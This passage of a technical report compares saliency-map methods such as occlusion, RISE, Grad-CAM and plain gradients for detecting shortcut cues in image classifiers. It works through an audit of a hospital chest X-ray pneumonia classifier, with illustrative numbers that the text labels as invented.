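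The tests also assume that one ranking can describe the classifier. This requires the best set of two regions to contain the best single region, the best set of three to contain the best two, and so on. Consider a classifier with the score max(0.5c, a × b), where a, b and c are regions that count as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The best single region is c, but the best pair is a and b. Revealing the regions in the order c, a, b gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while the order a, b, c gives 0, 1 and 1. Both orders average 0.67. In the deletion test, which hides the regions in the same order, both average 0.33. The tests therefore give the same scores to two maps that disagree about which region matters most.

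### Retraining the model or repairing the image

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed, addresses the objection that the test images look strange. As Sakowicz describes it, the tester makes a map of every image in the dataset, removes a share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, trains the classifier again on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy. The tester repeats this with larger shares. The new network is trained on images that contain the fill, so the fill's unfamiliarity should no longer cause errors.

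ROAR needs a new training run for each method at every share of pixels removed, and its result applies to the method as a whole rather than to the map of one X-ray. Nishankar and colleagues list ROAR as a benchmark of gradient methods on convolutional networks, so it does not show how those methods compare with occlusion.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether a new classifier can learn the task without the removed pixels, whereas the deletion test measures whether the original classifier relies on them. Suppose the pneumonia classifier recognises the hospital from the metal token and doesn't use a line of text that identifies the hospital equally well. A correct map highlights the token. After the tester removes the token from every image, the new network learns to use the text and loses no accuracy, so the correct map gets a bad score. The new network can also learn to use the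 removed area itself as a cue if only one hospital's X-rays have a grey rectangle where the token was.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020) encountered the same distinction when they trained networks to draw maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained one version using a single fixed classifier and another using a changing pool of classifiers, which they kept training on masked images. Using the pool reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they warn that the second version finds regions that any classifier might use, and may be unsuitable for interpreting a particular one.

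ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original classifier and repairs the image instead. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The hospital could use it with only black-box access. Removing a small token this way leaves nearly plain background, but removing half a lung leaves a smooth smear that no real X-ray contains. ROAD therefore reduces the problem of strange images but does not eliminate it. Because it still removes pixels, it may also favour methods that remove pixels themselves.

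### Images with a known answer

Researchers can also construct images so that they know which parts matter. FunnyBirds (2023) is a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from separate parts. Researchers can render a bird without its beak, which leaves no hole in the image, and compare the map with the change in the score when a part is removed. Of the six earlier benchmarks Nishankar and colleagues list, FunnyBirds is the only one that makes a controlled comparison between convolutional networks and a standard vision transformer. It covers gradient methods, Grad-CAM and its relatives, and occlusion.

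Rendering avoids strange fills, but removing one part at a time is still a form of occlusion. The test therefore misses duplicate evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species.

The tasks Yona and Greenfeld designed avoid this by making a single object determine the label. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. A network that accurate must be using the right object, so a correct map has to highlight that object. In their examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object. The espresso network is a less certain standard, because it was only about 77% accurate and may have been responding to something else in some pairs.

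Even a perfect result on artificial images may not carry over to X-rays, where disease has vague edges and several signs can appear together.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using up to 1,000 photographs. In their localisation test, the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. For each method described so far in this report, the table shows the share of hits on four of the networks and the average over all eight.

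| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
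| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The ranking of the methods changes considerably from one network to another. The average correlation between networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. A method that does well on an older convolutional network may therefore do badly on the transformer in a newer product.

The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and a random point scored 0.61. Any map with its peak near the centre will usually score a hit. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total that lies within the object's exact outline. On this stricter measure, a random map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. The researchers computed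 this measure only for gradient methods, including Grad-CAM, so it does not show whether occlusion would do better.

A test that crops the image has a similar weakness. Phang and colleagues used a measure that enlarges the region a map selects and checks whether the classifier still recognises it. The measure penalises large regions. A fixed rectangle in the centre, which depends on neither the image nor the classifier, scored better than nearly all the trained networks they compared it with.

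Localisation tests also reward plausibility rather than faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car from the road. A localisation test would count a map that correctly highlights the road as a miss.

Nishankar and colleagues also included two tests of faithfulness. The first, faithfulness correlation, changed 224 features at a time, 20 times per image, and compared the resulting changes in the score with the map's values. It did not distinguish the methods, whose averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085. The results for single images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 to 0.25. With 20 trials, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, so an auditor who used these settings on one X-ray would be measuring mostly noise.

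The second test, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 features at each step. It separated the methods somewhat better, though the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Although the test removes pixels, it did not always favour methods that hide them. RISE beat the plain gradient on four networks and lost on the other four. On MaxViT, a transformer that combines local and image-wide attention, the plain gradient scored 0.307, sliding-window occlusion 0.153, RISE 0.065 and Grad-CAM −0.093.

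Tests of stability, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, showed a clearer pattern. On ResNet-50, the measured change was 0.24 for SmoothGrad, 0.27 for Grad-CAM and 0.33 for RISE, but 0.77 for the plain gradient and 0.94 for sliding-window occlusion. RISE stayed between 0.19 and 0.44 on all eight networks. Møller and colleagues used a related measure and also found RISE much steadier than the plain gradient, at 0.36 against 1.33. RISE and SmoothGrad are probably steadier because RISE averages thousands of scores and SmoothGrad averages many gradients. Stability alone does not make a map useful to an auditor, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

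Software can affect the results too. When Nishankar and colleagues retested Grad-CAM's stability on ViT-B/16 with their own code on 100 images, they measured a change of 0.27 instead of 1.94. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

### Which comparisons survive a change of test

The next table combines these results. The deletion and insertion column uses the ResNet50 scores from Muzellec and colleagues, without their filter. The other two columns count wins across the eight networks in the Nishankar benchmark.

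| Comparison | Deletion and insertion | Pointing game | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE and plain gradient | RISE better | RISE 6, ties 2 | RISE 8 |
| Sliding window and plain gradient | Almost equal | Sliding window 8 | 4 each |
| RISE and SmoothGrad | RISE better | SmoothGrad 6, ties 2 | RISE 5, SmoothGrad 3 |
| RISE and Grad-CAM | RISE better | Grad-CAM 6, RISE 2 | Grad-CAM 5, RISE 3 |
| RISE and sliding window | RISE better | Sliding window 7, RISE 1 | RISE 8 |

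Only RISE's advantage over the plain gradient holds in all three columns, although the faithfulness estimate split evenly. Against SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, RISE wins when the test hides pixels and usually loses when the test checks whether the brightest point is on the object. The general claim that occlusion is more faithful than gradient saliency therefore does not hold. Even the two occlusion methods swap ranks, which suggests that averaging and the choice of test matter at least as much as whether a method hides pixels or computes derivatives.

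Because rankings of attribution methods transfer so poorly between networks, the hospital's auditor can learn more by testing maps on the pneumonia classifier itself. The deletion test takes 225 queries per map if it removes 224 pixels at a time from a 224 × 224 image. The auditor should run the same test on a random ranking of the pixels and on a plain blob in the centre of the X-ray. If an attribution map does no better than the blob, its score is no evidence that it describes the classifier.

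## Whether the maps reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue

A map that beats the central blob on the deletion test describes the pneumonia classifier to some extent. The auditor still has to find out whether the classifier relies on something it should ignore. In experiments, maps often highlight a visible cue that the auditor already suspects, but they are unreliable for finding one nobody has thought of. They also cannot show that the classifier uses no shortcut.

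### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can test maps on a network they have trained to use a chosen cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

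The researchers made maps with 15 methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide random combinations of regions and fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights the whole background and leaves the animal dark. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. SSIM averaged 0.59 for LIME, 0.58 for KernelSHAP, 0.62 for the plain gradient and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, so hiding regions had no advantage over computing derivatives. Every method scored at least 0.78 on a second comparison, but that test was lenient because it weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background alone, and so partly compared each method with itself.

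Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other cues were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

To check whether a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. They added the cue and measured the share of images that the network then assigned to that class. Measuring this share, called the spurious score, requires only querying the network. They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

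The table shows how closely four kinds of gradient map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Every image contained the tag, but only the reliant networks used it.

| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, normal | Knees, reliant | Knees, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
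| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of reliant networks highlighted the tag, but so did many maps of normal networks. For the plain gradient on dogs, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the reliant network's. A bright tag on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Some of these false alarms may reflect a real response to the tag that is too small to change the normal network's answer.

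The comparison between reliant and normal networks is more informative than any single value. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same measure to artificial heat maps and got 0.965 for pure noise and 1.000 for a perfect map. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the measure probably depends heavily on how the maps are prepared.

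The 2022 study did not test occlusion. An occlusion map is less prone to this kind of false alarm if the auditor reads the actual drops, because covering a tag that the network hardly uses produces a small drop. But a strange-looking fill can cause other false alarms.

### Looking for a cue nobody has named

A map can highlight a metal token only if the X-ray contains one, so an auditor could make 100 excellent maps and never see the cue. If 1 in 500 X-rays in the hospital's archive carries another hospital's token, a random sample of 100 has an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

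Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether the maps of a network that relies on a cue look unusual when the cue is absent. For the tag on hand X-rays, they compared that network's maps of untagged images with a normal network's maps of the same images. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. An auditor could not make this comparison without a normal version of the supplier's classifier. Low similarity also may not indicate reliance on the tag, because maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ this much. The researchers concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed an unknown cue.

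Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the maps contain information about a model's reliance on the wrong cue, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two groups using maps from 140 of the networks, and tested it on maps from the other 60. It classified 80% of heat maps correctly when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the cue, provided they came from the class the cue belonged to.

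So the maps contain traces of a shortcut that a person would miss. However, the classifier that detected them had learned from dozens of networks with the same planted cue, so it might not recognise a new cue. The hospital also has only one pneumonia classifier, and nobody has labelled it as reliant on a shortcut or normal.

### How people judge a model from its maps

In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and gradient maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people who saw the model that relied on the background said the maps highlighted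 the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong.

The 2022 study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been told about shortcuts. A control group that saw only the model's answers gave it a median of 4. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had been told about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a white-box method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

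Other user studies are no more encouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues, cited in the 2020 paper, found that heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of gradient methods, improved people's understanding of a classifier but helped them little in predicting its answers on new images. Nguyen and colleagues, cited in the 2022 paper, found heat maps no more effective than showing people similar training images. Neither of Adebayo's own user studies included occlusion maps, so they don't show whether people would have done better with the soft blobs of occlusion maps than with the speckle of gradient maps.

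### Maps beside clinicians' markings

Researchers can also compare the maps with doctors' markings of where the disease is. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a 2022 study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, that did this with chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. The team made maps for ten findings, such as collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They tested occlusion and six methods that need the model's internals, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on three convolutional network designs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined them again to show how well radiologists agree.

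All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM came closest, but it fell furthest behind them on small findings and complicated shapes. Averaged over the findings, the saliency maps' overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the radiologists'. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Poor overlap does not prove that a map is wrong. The classifier may be using another cue, as with the car recognised from the road, or it may need only part of the diseased area. In the prostate study, Krebs and colleagues point out that pathologists' outlines also enclose healthy tissue. A map that picks out only the cancerous structures can then overlap poorly with the outline. They therefore measured the share of the map that fell inside the outline, without requiring the map to fill it.

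The prostate classifier that Krebs and colleagues worked on came from an earlier, more favourable study, *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network* (2023). In it, Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues made occlusion maps of the classifier and compared the highlighted tissue with the patterns pathologists look for. The paper's highlights state that the network used all the structures a pathologist can observe. Krebs and colleagues name some of these, such as densely packed nuclei and nuclei in a single chain. They also report that the network classified every test slide correctly, though the slides came from only ten patients.

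This is good evidence that the network uses proper signs of cancer, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses a shortcut. For instance, if slides from cancer patients had a slightly different stain, the cancerous structures would have that colour too, and a map that highlighted them would look right even if the network relied partly on the colour.

An average rating can also hide the maps that matter most to an auditor looking for shortcuts. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, describes a clinician review of 100 Grad-CAM maps. The reviewers gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5 and found that 95 matched the expected abnormality at least partly, but they saw attention to visible artefacts in nine. The next step would be to cover the artefacts in those nine X-rays and run the classifier again. The review included only X-rays that the classifier got right,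 so it left out any mistakes that a shortcut had caused.

### What a location map cannot show

A map shows which regions of an image matter to the model, but not which features in those regions matter. The problem is worst when the wrong cue overlaps the proper evidence. For example, a chest drain crosses the lung, so a bright patch over the lung could mean that the model relies on the drain or on signs of the collapsed lung itself.

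A cue that fills the whole image has no specific location for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four gradient methods did poorly on the blurred background, even though it covered a large, well-defined area. They also cite a hip-fracture network that relied on scanner type, which can affect every pixel of an X-ray.

A simple example shows how misleading the maps can be. Suppose a classifier ignores anatomy, and its logit is 10 times the average brightness of the X-ray, where black is 0 and white is 1. The derivative is the same at every pixel, so the plain gradient map is one flat colour. If the auditor divides the X-ray into 49 windows and hides each with black, the drop for a window is

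10 × (average brightness of the window) / 49

The occlusion map is therefore a coarse copy of the X-ray, brightest over the spine and the heart because they are pale. A radiologist might well conclude that the classifier relies on the anatomy. Gradient times input gives a sharper copy, which would make that conclusion even more convincing. The auditor can expose the classifier's reliance on overall brightness by slightly brightening the whole X-ray and running the classifier again.

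For these reasons, reassuring maps cannot show that a classifier has no shortcut. If an auditor maps 100 random X-rays, any cue present in at least 3% of the archive has at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But the auditor will notice it only if it fits into the occlusion window, has no duplicate elsewhere in the image, does not overlap the disease and is strong enough to show up on the map. Accuracy at hospitals that contributed no training images is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to locate the cue.

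### Matched images

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to compare the model's outputs on two images that differ only in that cue. The auditor can cover a token, add one, change the colour of a wall or put the same object on another background. Unlike a map, this comparison can separate colour from position, and it works on cues that fill the whole image.

Lei You's *DECAF* tested pairs of computer-generated scenes that differed in only one property. The networks had to recognise an object's shape, but during training the colour of the wall also predicted the answer. *DECAF* compared the networks' responses to pairs that differed only in wall colour with their responses to pairs that differed only in shape. As an independent check, it reversed the link between wall colour and shape, which harms a network that relies on the wall. Across 52 saved stages of training, the excess response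 to the wall correlated at 0.936 with the harm from the reversal.

This is stronger evidence of reliance than a wall that is bright on a map, and the method needs only the model's scores. The full *DECAF* procedure, which also scores the partly cleared images, took 18 queries per image in its test on photographs, while comparing only the finished pair takes two queries.

The limitation is that somebody has to name the cue and change it without affecting the rest of the image. This is easy with a wall in a generated scene, but harder with the marks that a type of scanner leaves on a real X-ray.

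### Describing a class in words

UNBOX searches for cues without maps or images from the auditor. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use a text-to-image model and two language models to find descriptions that give a class a high probability:

1. The text-to-image model draws a picture from a short description, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. The classifier returns its probability for the chosen class.
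3. One language model suggests how to change the description, based on whether the probability is rising or falling and how far it is from the target.
4. The other language model rewrites the description, and the process starts again, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The program also draws a picture from each important word in the successful descriptions and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. For one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel" even when no snorkel was present.

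Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water so that the background usually indicates the type of bird. They had another model describe the high-scoring pictures and counted the words in its descriptions. "Branch" stood out for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. They then used the words to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier to do better on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. They did the same for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

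| How the researchers found the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX, from output probabilities | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| B2T, from the training images | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| DEXTER, from the weights | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The words were evidently good enough to sort the images. The search for words works without data, but retraining needs the training images and control of the model. The accuracies are therefore those of a repaired classifier that a hospital with black-box access couldn't produce. Retraining also lowered the average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 91.0%.

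A frequent word is also only a possible cue, which the auditor would have to test on matched images. A text-to-image model tends to draw ducks on water, so "water" could become common in the pictures even if the classifier relied only on the duck. Carnemolla and colleagues also wrongly state that LIME cannot work with black-box access, since it needs only scores.

UNBOX seems less suited to the hospital's problem. It does poorly on textures and fine colour patterns, which are hard to put into words, and a general text-to-image model may not draw realistic X-rays with metal tokens. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics cards, so 1,000 rounds take about four hours per class. UNBOX makes more sense for a classifier that sorts everyday photographs into many classes.

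### The hospital's audit from start to finish

The hospital's auditor can use occlusion maps to search for wrong cues and matched images to test whether the model relies on them. The results below are invented, but a real audit would use the same calculations.

The auditor draws 100 X-rays at random from the archive for the search, at most one per patient. For the test, the auditor sets aside 800 other X-rays, 400 with a metal token in the top left corner and 400 with none. Testing the hypothesis on the X-rays used to form it would exaggerate the effect.

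The auditor makes two occlusion maps for each of the 100 X-rays, one by filling windows with mid-grey and one by blurring them. Each map uses 49 separate windows, so each X-ray takes 99 queries including one for the unedited image, or 9,900 queries for the whole set. The auditor then averages the drops in the logit separately for X-rays with and without a token.

Suppose 40 of the X-rays have a token in the top left window. Hiding that window lowers their logit by an average of 0.8 with a grey fill and 0.5 with blur, but changes the logit of the other 60 by less than 0.1. Hiding a window over the ribs lowers the logit by 0.6 with grey but only 0.05 with blur. The auditor suspects that the grey square itself caused most of the drop over the ribs, and sets that window aside to check with other fills.

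Before looking at any more scores, the auditor writes down what the test should show if the classifier relies on the token. Covering the token should lower the probability of pneumonia, and adding it should raise the probability. The auditor also keeps the requirement from the start of the audit that covering the token should change the probability by less than 0.05 on at least 95% of X-rays.

To test whether the model relies on the token, the auditor covers each token with a plain rectangle of background from another X-ray and, as a control, covers an area of the same size in the opposite corner. These X-rays also have a line of text that identifies the hospital, so the auditor covers that too, both alone and together with the token. On the 400 X-rays without a token, the auditor pastes in either a token or, as a control, a blank piece of background.

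If n is the number of X-rays and s is the standard deviation of the changes, the 95% interval for the average change is

average ± 1.96 × s / √n

For covering the token, the average is −0.11 and s is 0.16, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.16 / 20, or about 0.016.

| Edit | Average change in probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the token | −0.11 | −0.126 to −0.094 |
| Cover the opposite corner | −0.004 | −0.007 to −0.001 |
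| Cover the line of text | −0.02 | −0.026 to −0.014 |
| Cover the token and the text | −0.19 | −0.210 to −0.170 |
| Add a token | +0.07 | 0.056 to 0.084 |
| Add blank background | +0.002 | −0.001 to 0.005 |

Covering the token and adding it have opposite effects, as the hypothesis predicted, and the controls barely change the score, so the token affects this classifier's answers. Covering the token and the text together has an effect of 0.19, while their separate effects add up to 0.13. This suggests that the classifier can partly rely on either one when the other is covered. The auditor should repeat that comparison with logits, because the curve of the sigmoid can produce the same pattern even without this redundancy.

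The hospital's requirement applies to individual X-rays rather than the average. Suppose covering the token changed the probability by less than 0.05 on 236 of the 400 X-rays. That is 59%, with an interval of about 54% to 64%, so the classifier fails the 95% requirement. The auditor should also look for X-rays on which covering the token raised the probability, because increases and decreases partly cancel in the average.

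The effect looks smaller when measured by the spurious score. Suppose 300 of the 400 X-rays without a token had a probability below 0.5, and adding a token moved 24 of them above it. The score is 24/300, or 8%, which Adebayo and colleagues would class as normal. They used their cut-offs to separate networks they had deliberately made reliant on a spurious cue from networks they had not. A product can score below their limit of 0.1 and still be unacceptable to a hospital, because a cue can change the probabilities a lot without moving many X-rays above 0.5.

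The tests take 3,200 queries, which brings the audit's total to 13,100. The whole audit costs about $13 if the supplier charges $1 per 1,000 queries, or $13,100 if it charges $1 per query. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the audit takes two weeks.

### What gradients would have added

With the weights, the auditor could have searched far more of the archive. Plain gradients take 0.03 seconds per map, so mapping 20,000 X-rays would take about ten minutes. If 1 in 500 carries another hospital's token, the search would include about 40 of them, while the sample of 100 would probably include none. The auditor could rank the maps by the fraction of total saliency that lies outside the chest and inspect those with the highest fractions.

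Gradients might also have shown whether the score is more sensitive to the edges of the letter or to the metal around it. A 32-pixel occlusion window cannot separate the two. With black-box access, the auditor can find out by covering only the letter, then swapping the token for one with a different letter.

With gradient maps, the auditor would still have needed to cover the token and measure the change, because the maps often highlighted the planted tag even for networks that ignored it. However, access to the weights would have let the auditor score edited images for free, and so test many more suspected cues than the token and the line of text.
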